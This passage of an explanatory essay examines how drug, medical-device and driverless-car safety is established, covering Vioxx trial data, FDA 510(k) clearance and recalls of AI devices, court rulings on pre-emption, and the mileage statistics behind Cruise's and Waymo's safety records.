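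Psaty and Kronmal accept that counting only patients on treatment may detect more harm if a drug is harmful only while people take it. But this method misses harm that continues after the last dose, and it can miss people who stop because the drug is making them ill. In APPROVe, 32% of patients stopped rofecoxib early, compared with 25% on placebo, and high blood pressure was one of the main reasons.

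The FDA noticed the excess deaths even in the less alarming count. In December 2001 it asked Merck whether the bodies overseeing the trials knew about them. Merck answered that the differences were "most consistent with chance fluctuations". One trial was still running without a data and safety monitoring board, the outside group that can recommend stopping a trial. Merck had not told the hospitals' ethics committees about the deaths because it did not believe there was a safety issue. The trial continued for about two more years, during which 20 more patients died on rofecoxib and 12 on placebo.

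### Who had to prove what

Merck's reply put the burden of proof on anyone who claimed that the drug was harmful. The results from Ross and his colleagues show how much this mattered. The third column of the table shows whether the data proved harm by the usual 5% standard. The last column shows whether the data ruled out a 50% increase in risk, a test that puts the burden on the company.

| Data up to | Risk relative to placebo (95% interval) | Harm proven? | 50% increase ruled out? |
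|---|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 (0.93 to 5.81) | No | No |
| June 2001 | 1.35 (1.00 to 1.96) | Borderline | No |
| April 2002 | 1.39 (1.07 to 1.80) | Yes | No |
| September 2004 | 1.43 (1.16 to 1.76) | Yes | No |

Under the first standard, the drug could have stayed on sale without restriction until 2001 or 2002, but it would have failed the second at every date. Merck used a rule of the second kind in its own trial of the rotavirus vaccine RotaTeq.

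The second standard would be too strict if applied to every possible side effect, because few drugs have enough data to rule out a 50% increase in every serious illness. It makes more sense when there is a specific reason for concern, as there was after VIGOR. By then the FDA could have asked for a large trial to measure heart attacks, but it had less power to insist on one than before approval, since its main threat against a drug already on sale was to withdraw it.

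### How typical Vioxx was

In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They counted three kinds of safety event: a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning (the most prominent warning on an American drug label) and an FDA safety communication to doctors and the public. Of the 222 products, 71 (32%) had at least one such event. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

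These figures suggest that serious risks often go undetected before approval, and that patients may take a drug for years before anyone recognises its risks. Events were more frequent among psychiatric drugs, drugs approved through the FDA's accelerated pathway, and drugs approved close to the agency's deadline for a decision, which in Kelsey's time was 60 days.

But companies withdrew only three of the 222 drugs (1.4%), one of which was valdecoxib, another COX-2 painkiller. The other events were 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications, which usually change how doctors use a drug but leave its approval in place. The judgement behind the approval held for nearly all of these drugs.

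The low rate of withdrawal is good evidence that the FDA seldom approves a drug it later has to remove, but weaker evidence that the remaining drugs do more good than harm. Vioxx would have counted as a success in any study of withdrawals that ended in August 2004. The 32% is also an imperfect measure of missed harm, since it leaves out risks nobody has recognised yet and includes some warnings about risks that later studies may not confirm.

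### Looking harder for benefits than for harms

The philosopher Jacob Stegenga argues that undiscovered harms are a predictable result of how medical research works. In *Hollow Hunt for Harms* (2016), he argues that researchers often increase a trial's power to detect benefits at the expense of its power to detect harms. They choose a sample large enough to show the benefit, but it may be too small to reveal a less frequent harm. They also exclude patients who are old, frail or taking other medicines, although these patients are often the most likely to be harmed. Companies seldom publish the first trials in humans, and after approval regulators rely heavily on voluntary reports from doctors. Stegenga concludes that medicine systematically underestimates the harms of its treatments, and in *Medical Nihilism* (2018) he uses this conclusion to support a broader argument for low confidence in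 medical treatments.

VIGOR fits much of this account. Its main hypothesis was about the stomach, its design included no separate analysis of heart attacks, and it excluded anyone who had had one in the previous year. Such exclusions can greatly reduce a trial's power to detect harm. Only 4% of the patients in VIGOR had a history of heart disease or stroke that called for aspirin under FDA criteria, but they had 38% of the heart attacks.

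Some of the imbalance is justified. It would be wrong to give an experimental drug to people with weak hearts just to get more heart attacks to compare. And a trial tests one or two benefits but may record a hundred kinds of side effect, so about five of these would differ "significantly" between the groups by chance. If regulators acted on each one, they would keep many useful drugs from patients. But VIGOR's result can't be dismissed as one stray difference among a hundred, because the investigators had foreseen a difference in clotting before the trial began.

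Defenders of long-established drugs can also reply that years of use test a drug's safety. If millions of people have taken a drug for years and studies have found no reproducible harm, that should lower the probability that the drug is dangerous. How much it should do so depends on how likely someone was to notice a harm if one existed.

Ordinary use was a poor test of Vioxx's safety. A doctor with 100 patients like those in APPROVe would expect 1.5 clots in a year if they all took the drug and 0.8 if none did, a difference too small to notice. Researchers with large databases had a better chance, but their studies disagreed. As Bresalier and colleagues summarise them, a Canadian study found no increase in heart attacks, another found an increase only at high doses, and a third found an increase that rose with the dose, but only in the first 90 days of use.

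Stegenga's argument is therefore strongest for harms that resemble common illnesses, such as heart attacks or depression, while the reply is strongest for distinctive harms that appear quickly, such as a severe allergic reaction within an hour of a dose. If a widely used drug has no record of causing such distinctive, quick harms, that is strong evidence that it is safe in that respect. Having no record of causing heart attacks or depression means little unless someone has compared the drug's users with similar people who did not take it.

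### What American courts take approval to settle

People who believe an approved product injured them sometimes sue the maker for failing to warn them. The company may answer that federal law pre-empts the claim, meaning that it overrides any state law requiring a different warning. Courts must then decide what the agency's approval of the label settled.

In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that FDA approval of a drug's label does not normally block a claim that its warning was inadequate. Diana Levine, a musician from Vermont, had lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan and some of it entered an artery. The label warned of this danger but did not forbid the method of injection. By six votes to three, the Court upheld the jury's verdict for her. It reasoned that a drug company remains responsible for its label after approval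 and can strengthen a warning without waiting for the FDA's permission. The claim fails if there is clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning. The dissenters thought that juries should not second-guess the agency's judgement about a drug's safety.

The Court gave more weight to approval in *Monsanto v. Durnell*, a case about the weedkiller Roundup. John Durnell said that two decades of exposure had given him cancer, and a Missouri court awarded him $1.25 million, according to News From The States. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which registers pesticides and approves their labels, had never required a cancer warning. On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled seven to two for Monsanto (Hjelmaas, 2026, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*).

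The rulings differ largely because the statutes differ. The pesticide law forbids states to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones, and the Court held that a jury verdict for Durnell would impose such a requirement. The drug law in *Levine* had no such clause for prescription drugs. According to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Holds FIFRA Preempts State Law Failure to Warn Claims* (2026), the Court also rejected an argument based on a provision that makes registration only prima facie evidence, which others can rebut, that a pesticide complies with the law.

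The ruling does not establish that Roundup is safe. National Law Review's *SCOTUS* (2026) describes it as covering cases where, at the least, the EPA has evaluated the risk in question. The EPA had done so repeatedly since 1974 and concluded that glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, was not likely to cause cancer in humans. But the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic" in 2015, and in 2022 a federal appeals court threw out the health part of the EPA's 2020 review because the evidence did not adequately support it.

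At the hearing, Durnell's lawyer pointed out that a drug's label can become unlawful after approval when new data appear. The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court split over Roundup cancer warning lawsuit* reports his argument that pesticide users should not have less protection than drug users, since the EPA receives less rigorous data at the start than the FDA does. Justice Jackson wrote in dissent that the majority had misread the law and left Durnell with no remedy.

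The law firm Dechert (2026) reads the decision as applying beyond pesticides to other products under similar statutes, including over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods. A good argument for one national label is that juries in 50 states could otherwise demand 50 different warnings, and too many warnings can make the important ones easy to miss.

But lawsuits also bring out evidence that regulators have not seen or studied closely. Litigation over Vioxx made available the memorandum about VIGOR's missing heart attacks, Merck's internal count of deaths in the Alzheimer's trials and the patient data that Ross and his colleagues pooled. Under a rule like the one in *Durnell*, courts might have dismissed many of those suits before Merck had to hand over its files.

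## AI medical devices cleared because they resemble older ones

A company has to test a new drug on patients before the FDA will approve it, but most makers of medical devices don't have to do this. They can ask for clearance, which is permission to sell a device because it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Most AI medical devices in the United States have gone through this process, called 510(k) after the section of the law that describes it.

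### How the 510(k) process works

FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)* sets out the steps:

1. The maker names a predicate, a similar device that is already legally on sale. This can be a device sold before 28 May 1976, when the present law took effect, or one that the FDA has itself cleared since then.
2. The maker shows that the new device has the same intended use as the predicate.
3. If the technology is the same too, the devices are substantially equivalent. If it differs, the maker has to show that the difference raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness, and that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one. The evidence can include patient data, but bench tests and software validation may be enough.
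4. The FDA usually decides within 90 days. If it agrees, it sends a letter of clearance and the maker can start selling immediately.

The stricter process is premarket approval, which the FDA generally requires for high-risk devices such as replacement heart valves, unless they are equivalent to certain older ones. The maker has to submit full reports of its studies, and the FDA approves the device only if it finds a "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. According to figures that the Supreme Court cited from a 1987 hearing, the agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on each of these reviews and 20 hours on each 510(k). In 2005 it cleared 3,148 devices through 510(k) and gave premarket approval to 32.

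### Equivalence and safety

Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after her Medtronic pacemaker failed in 1990. Her doctor thought the likely cause was a defect in the lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart. The FDA had cleared the lead in 1982 through its 510(k) process. Lohr sued under Florida law, and Medtronic argued that federal device law overrode her claims. In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court let her case go ahead. It agreed with a lower court that the 510(k) process is "focused on equivalence, not safety". It also quoted the FDA's letter to Medtronic, which warned that clearance did "not in any way denote official FDA approval of your device".

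In the second case, a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery. His doctor had used it in a type of artery that the label warned against, and had inflated it beyond its rated pressure. This device had premarket approval. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to one that federal law barred claims under state law that challenged the device's safety. Premarket approval, it reasoned, "is federal safety review". Patients can therefore sue more easily over a device that the FDA has checked less thoroughly. (Prescription drugs, as in *Wyeth v. Levine*, come under a different statute.)

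The FDA later asked the Institute of Medicine to review the 510(k) process. The resulting report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), concluded that, with some exceptions, the process is not intended to evaluate whether devices are safe and effective, and recommended replacing it. A predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an earlier device. The chain of comparisons often leads back to a product sold before 1976, and nobody had systematically assessed those original devices. Even when applications involved new technological characteristics, the FDA found substantial equivalence in 99.5% of those it decided in fiscal years 2005 to 2007, according to the report.

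A long chain can also hide a gradual decline. Suppose a program finds 95% of tumours, and each successor finds 1% fewer than the one before, a difference too small for its maker's tests to detect. The tenth successor would find only 86%, although every comparison had seemed to show equivalence.

The law firm Butler Snow disputes this view, arguing that clearance does provide reasonable assurance of safety and that the Court's remark was dictum, a comment not needed to decide the case. The remark seems more important than that, since the Court used it to explain why clearance had not imposed any federal requirement on the lead's design. But the firm's broader point has some support in the law. Since 1990 the statute has required a device with different technology to be as safe and effective as its predicate, and the FDA can ask for clinical data to check this. If the predicate has a good safety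 record, equivalence to it is evidence of safety.

The Institute of Medicine complained that the available information could not support firm conclusions about whether cleared devices were safe or dangerous. It saw no public-health crisis, and thought that long use of the older devices gave "at least a level of confidence" in them. As with Vioxx, long use reveals some harms better than others. Surgeons will notice if a clamp breaks, but if a program overlooks a tumour, the result looks like any other late diagnosis.

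### AI devices on the FDA's list

The FDA keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices that it has authorised since 1995. The list had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to a commercial guide, IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The latest breakdown by type of review comes from a study reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Of the 1,430 devices authorised by the end of 2025, 1,376 (96%) went through 510(k). The FDA says its list is not comprehensive. It finds AI devices mainly by searching its own public summaries for AI-related terms, so the true number is uncertain.

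Most of these devices did not have to be tested on patients, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University, told Reuters that makers instead cite earlier devices, which had no AI. That makes equivalence harder to judge. An engineer can read the rules that a conventional program uses to measure a tumour, but a machine-learning program derives its rules from examples and may fail on patients who differ from those examples in ways nobody thought to check.

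The FDA does check these products before clearing them. In October 2025 a petition on behalf of Harrison.ai asked it to exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k) review under certain conditions. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency refused on 1 April 2026. The FDA said that over several years it had put every application under one product code on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of those makers already had a similar device on the market. If their new devices had been exempt, the FDA would not have found these problems before sale.

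The number of problems the FDA finds depends partly on its staff. Current and former employees told Reuters that a unit that tested AI devices lost about 15 of its roughly 40 scientists in early 2025, and that the workload of some reviewers nearly doubled. The health department replied that the FDA holds AI devices to the same rigorous standards as any other product and is still recruiting.

### Recalls of AI devices

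*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of how these devices fare after clearance. The researchers searched the FDA's recall database for 950 AI devices and found that 60 (6.3%) had been recalled. They counted each pairing of a recall notice with a device as one recall event, which gave 182 events for the 60 devices. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, which accounted for 109 events.

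Of the 182 recall events, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the proportion reported for all 510(k) devices. That percentage is a share of recall events, not of AI devices or of recalled devices. Only about 3.4% of all the AI devices had a recall that early. The early recalls still matter because better testing before sale might have caught faults that users discover within months.

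Lee and colleagues also compared devices with and without clinical validation reported in their FDA summaries, meaning a test on patients or on existing patient data. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. For example, if 4% of devices with reported validation were recalled, about 10% of the others would be.

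It is plausible that clinical tests catch faults before sale, but the study can't establish that they explain the difference:

- The validation data came from public summaries, which the FDA says omit most of what an application may contain. Some makers may have done tests that the summaries don't mention.
- The adjustments did not include how widely each device was used. A fault in a popular device is more likely to come to light. Companies listed on the stock market made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls, which may partly reflect larger sales. The researchers suggest pressure from investors as another explanation.
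- A recall means that someone found a problem and acted on it. A device with no recalls may be reliable, or its maker may not be looking very hard.

The study also left out software fixes that companies did not label as recalls, and had little follow-up for devices cleared after 2022. Both gaps would tend to make it undercount faults. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

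### A navigation system for sinus surgery

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. It had been on sale for about three years when Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

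Before the change, the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Since then, according to Reuters, it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the reports allege that the system gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. In one case, a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued.

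Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25 a year, an increase far too large to be due to chance. But calculating a rate of harm also requires the number of operations in each period. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation would have stayed about the same. Doctors may also have become more willing to report problems once they knew the system contained AI. The FDA warns that reports often lack detail, that several may describe the same incident, and that reports alone cannot establish blame.

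Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong. That fairly describes what a single report can establish. Integra also said that no credible evidence connected the system or its AI to any alleged injury, but this does not show that the system is safe, because the reports cannot rule out a connection either.

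Reuters could not verify the allegations in the two lawsuits. One alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology and ignored a surgeon's warning about unresolved problems. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says that it distributed the system but did not design or make it.

Investigators could get better evidence by comparing similar operations done with the old software, with the new software and without a navigation system. They could also check the recorded position of an instrument against the injury on a later scan. The reports on RotaShield likewise prompted researchers to look for stronger evidence.

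Reports can overstate a problem as well as miss one. The FDA received at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters it had reviewed all 16 and found that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. Outsiders can't check the company's count without the recordings.

### From one hospital to another

Even a careful clinical test may not show how an AI device will perform elsewhere. RAPS (2025) reports a warning from the cardiologist George Siontis and his colleagues that a device validated in one country or region may work less well on a different population.

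In 2018, John Zech and colleagues found that a program that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays did worse on images from an institution it had not been trained on. They trained it on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health in Maryland. Its score was the probability that it would rank a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect program 1. The program scored 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions and 0.815 on images from Indiana University, with a confidence interval for the latter from 0.745 to 0.885.

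The program had probably learned to recognise both hospitals and pneumonia. About a third of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against about 1% of the NIH images, and a program could identify an image's institution almost perfectly. Ranking patients by institution alone would have scored 0.861. That shortcut was useless in Indiana, where all the patients came from one source. The study tested a research program, not a cleared device, but a maker that tests its product only on images from the hospitals that supplied its training data could miss the same problem.

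A program can also become less useful at a new hospital even if it works just as well as before. Suppose it detects 90% of cases of a disease and raises a false alarm for 10% of patients without it. In a clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, about 69% of its alarms are correct. In a screening programme where 1% have it, only about 8% are. A doctor who learned to trust the alarms in the clinic would trust them too much in the screening programme.

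Conditions can also change over time at a single hospital, which may buy new scanners or begin to treat older patients while the software stays the same. A test from the year of clearance then reflects conditions that no longer exist.

Harrison.ai argued in its petition that radiologists would readily notice changes that made the software less safe, because they see the images themselves. The FDA rejected this argument because the true diagnosis may not be known until after the software has contributed to a mistake, and in breast screening a doctor often needs a biopsy to tell a correct alarm from a false one. The agency also cited the limits of monitoring devices after they are sold, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* (Becker's Hospital Review).

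### Approving changes in advance

The maker of a cleared device must submit a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The maker is the first to judge whether a change could do so. This rule suits hardware that stays much the same for years, but developers may want to retrain an AI program often, and a new application each time would delay improvements as well as mistakes.

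In 2022 Congress authorised an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, described in the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). In its first application, the maker sets out which changes it intends to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can later release changes that stay within it without a new application. The FDA published its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025.

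For example, a maker might plan to retrain a program on images from new scanners, and to release the result only if it finds at least as many tumours in a fixed set of test images. This helps because the maker chooses the pass mark before it sees the results. Merck did this in its trial of RotaTeq, but the 18-month split in the Vioxx data was chosen after the results were known. A change control plan also gives the FDA a say before release, which no outside regulator had over the chatbot update described later.

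When the FDA clears a device along with a plan for updating its software, it approves versions that do not exist yet. Its confidence in those versions is limited by how well the plan's tests catch faults, and small risks add up over many updates. Suppose each update has a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault, and the tests catch 80% of these faults. One update then has a 0.4% chance of letting a fault through, but over 20 updates the chance of at least one is about 8%. If the maker reuses the same test images, it may also gradually tune the software to them, which would make the tests less informative.

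Regulators made more use of these plans in 2026. When the FDA refused Harrison.ai's petition, it suggested them as another way to achieve some of the company's aims. An order that took effect on 17 June placed machine-learning software that measures features of medical images in the moderate-risk class if it has such a plan. PolicyRisk's *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools* notes that other makers can now seek 510(k) clearance by using the first device of this type as a predicate.

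The Congressional Research Service describes the FDA's recent approach as somewhat deregulatory in certain cases, including its updated guidance on wellness products and on software that supports doctors' decisions. By June 2026 the agency did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In August it published a discussion paper on such devices, which IntuitionLabs reports was "not intended to propose or implement policy changes".

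A change control plan covers changes that the maker decides to make. A program can also become less accurate because a hospital's patients or equipment have changed, and the plan alone does not detect this. Someone has to keep comparing the program's answers with the patients' eventual diagnoses. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure performance in ordinary use, and Congress has since required the agency to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee that performance.

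## Driverless cars and the number of miles needed to show safety

Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013. If driverless cars changed that death rate by even 10%, the difference would be more than 3,000 lives a year. Putting the cars on public roads and counting the crashes is the obvious way to measure their effect. In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, calculated how many miles the cars would have to drive for such a test to work.

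### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, took the human record as their benchmark: 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They asked how far the cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their own rate was no higher. The rule of three, with miles in place of patients, gives the answer:

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would cause three deaths on average over that distance. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it. At the time, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles.

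Driverless cars that caused 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would still have a 45% chance of failing this test by causing at least one death in 275 million miles. After one death, the distance needed to reach the same conclusion rises to about 435 million miles.

### Why a 20% improvement takes billions of miles

Driving 275 million miles without a death shows only that the cars are probably no worse than human drivers. Showing that they are 20% better takes about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the better cars about 43. The count for the cars varies by chance, typically by about 6.6, the square root of 43. The gap of about 11 deaths is 1.645 times that, which is just enough for 95% confidence.

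But if the cars really are 20% better, their actual count has only an even chance of being that low. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the cars would have to drive 11 billion miles to raise the chance to 80%. Halving the improvement roughly quadruples the distance needed, so showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

| Miles needed | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
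| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| To bound the rate at the human level, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To show a 20% improvement (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The columns for injuries and crashes are much more encouraging. Bishop (2016) argued in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that crashes might be the more important measure. Seat belts and airbags stop many crashes from becoming fatal, and driverless cars will still have them, so fewer crashes should mean fewer deaths. This argument is reasonable as long as driverless cars' crashes are about as deadly as human drivers' crashes.

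Kalra and Paddock thought even their figures were optimistic. They had treated the rates for human drivers as fixed and known, but the death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and many minor crashes go unreported. They concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety", and recommended simulation, pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence comes in.

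Waiting also has a drawback. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, pointed out that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in about six weeks. She called widespread deployment "the true test" and warned that it might never happen if safety standards were too strict. On this view, regulators have to let the public use the cars to get the evidence that would justify allowing it.

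### An even chance of lasting as long again

Software engineers had faced the same problem in aircraft and nuclear plants. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked what to conclude when a program has run for a long time without failing.

Suppose a product has passed n trials, and that beforehand every failure probability p from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely. This starting assumption is called a uniform prior. The chance that the product passes m more trials is the average of (1 − p)^(n+m) over all values of p, divided by the average of (1 − p)^n. Those averages are 1/(n + m + 1) and 1/(n + 1), so the chance is

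(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

When m equals n, this is just over one half. Littlewood and Strigini give the equivalent result for running time. A program that has run for some period without failure has an even chance of running for the same period again without failure. By this reasoning, a car that has gone a million miles without a failure has a 50% chance of reaching 2 million without one, a 10% chance of reaching 10 million and a 1% chance of reaching 100 million.

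Like the rule of three, the result assumes independent trials and unchanged conditions. It also assumes that nobody changes the product.

Littlewood and Strigini themselves call their version of the uniform prior "rather unrealistic". Another common prior, which gives more weight to low failure rates, raises the chance of running as long again without failure from 50% to 71%. Littlewood and Strigini reply that such differences can't close the gap of several orders of magnitude between the reliability a test shows and the reliability a safety-critical system needs. An observer with strong independent reasons to trust the product can conclude more, but much of that confidence then comes from those reasons.

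Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy would take more than a million years, on average, to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

They also checked whether engineers could save time by fixing bugs as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after researchers removed the first bug and 0.08% after they removed the sixth. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

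The bugs that remain late in testing are the ones that rarely cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Such a fault would not be a concern on a single computer, but in a fleet of 5,000 cars running continuously, it would cause an error about once a year.

### The Cruise collision

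On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission voted to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Cruise belonged mostly to General Motors at the time.

Less than two months later, on 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it. She survived with severe injuries. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the car moved again because its designers had programmed it to reach a safer position after a crash, and it had not detected the person under it.

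*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) identifies several faults that combined in the accident. The software did not recognise that a car in the next lane was about to hit a pedestrian, and it lost track of her after that car hit her. When the robotaxi began to pull over, the software no longer took into account that it had just run someone over, although her legs were partly visible in one camera's view. Cruise could have prevented the dragging by requiring the robotaxi to wait for a remote operator's confirmation before it moved again.

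Testing pedestrian detection and pulling over separately could easily have missed the danger. A car might reliably detect pedestrians who step into the road and reliably pull over after a minor collision, which is sensible after most crashes, but still do the wrong thing when a pedestrian is underneath it. If Cruise's tests never included a trapped pedestrian, its other miles could not make up for the missing trials.

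The crash also weakens Bishop's argument that fewer crashes should mean fewer deaths. How badly a crash injures someone depends partly on what the driver does next, and a human driver who has just hit a pedestrian would probably not drive on with her under the car.

Cruise did not volunteer to regulators that its car had dragged the woman. Its remote-assistance contractors seem to have known almost at once, and its crisis team worked it out early the next morning. Outside investigators hired by Cruise blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, among other things. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company soon stopped operating on public roads.

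The August permit showed that Cruise had met the state's conditions for carrying paying passengers, but it could not have shown that the cars killed fewer people than human drivers, because no company had driven far enough to establish that. Waymo's comparison with human drivers the following year, summarised in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), covered 7.1 million miles. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about 0.08 deaths over that distance.

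### Waymo's record

Waymo now has by far the most evidence. It says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, nearly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. The company compares its crashes with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The first three rows below show counts calculated from the reductions it publishes.

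| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury in a collision between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury in a front-to-rear collision | 169 | 88 | 48% |

These counts include crashes that other drivers caused. Waymo takes the counts for its own cars from reports that federal rules require, and builds the human baseline from police records and estimates of miles driven. It limits the baseline to passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because, by a federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

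A company that designs its own comparison can skew it in its own favor, and the last adjustment is the easiest to question. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% rather than 82%. Waymo's cars would be no safer than human drivers on this measure only if the whole baseline were more than five times the true rate.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* reports that studies of insurance claims also found substantial reductions. The largest study, described in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), covered 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than among human drivers generally, and 90% fewer than among drivers of the newest cars. The second comparison matters because Waymo's vehicles are also new, so modern safety equipment could explain some of their advantage.

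The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that it found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers had. The exception was Austin, where Waymo's crash rate was higher. Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there. The two results could both be right, since they cover different years and kinds of crash, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that a good average applies in every city.

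### Deaths and rare situations

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets than human drivers do, but the evidence about deaths is much weaker, even after 271 million miles. Human drivers at the 2013 national rate would have caused about three deaths over that distance. Waymo had three crashes with a serious injury or a death, and its main comparison does not separate the two. If none of the crashes was fatal, the upper bound on Waymo's death rate would be roughly the human rate. If all three were fatal, with one death in each, its rate would equal the human rate.

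The national figure is also an imperfect benchmark because it includes freeways, country roads and motorcyclists. The large fall in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but it is not direct evidence that deaths have fallen.

Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The comparison therefore contains no evidence about unmapped roads. It also leaves out freeways, so a passenger on a freeway in 2026 was relying on a record from slower streets.

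An average over millions of ordinary miles can also hide a fault that appears only in one unusual situation. In September 2025, a television station in Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation the next month. The Austin school district counted 19 such violations since the start of the school year, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

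Waymo announced a software recall in December after reports that its cars had not stopped for school buses. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that the company's safety chief said updates in place by 17 November had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. He also cited Waymo's low rate of injuries to pedestrians. But none of the violations had injured anyone, so they did not affect that rate, and crash statistics alone would not have revealed the fault until a car hit a child.

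In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the known violations had happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This shows that the fault remained, though the update may still have helped, because the period after it was longer and the fleet drove more miles. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, but those months included the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to record the violation.

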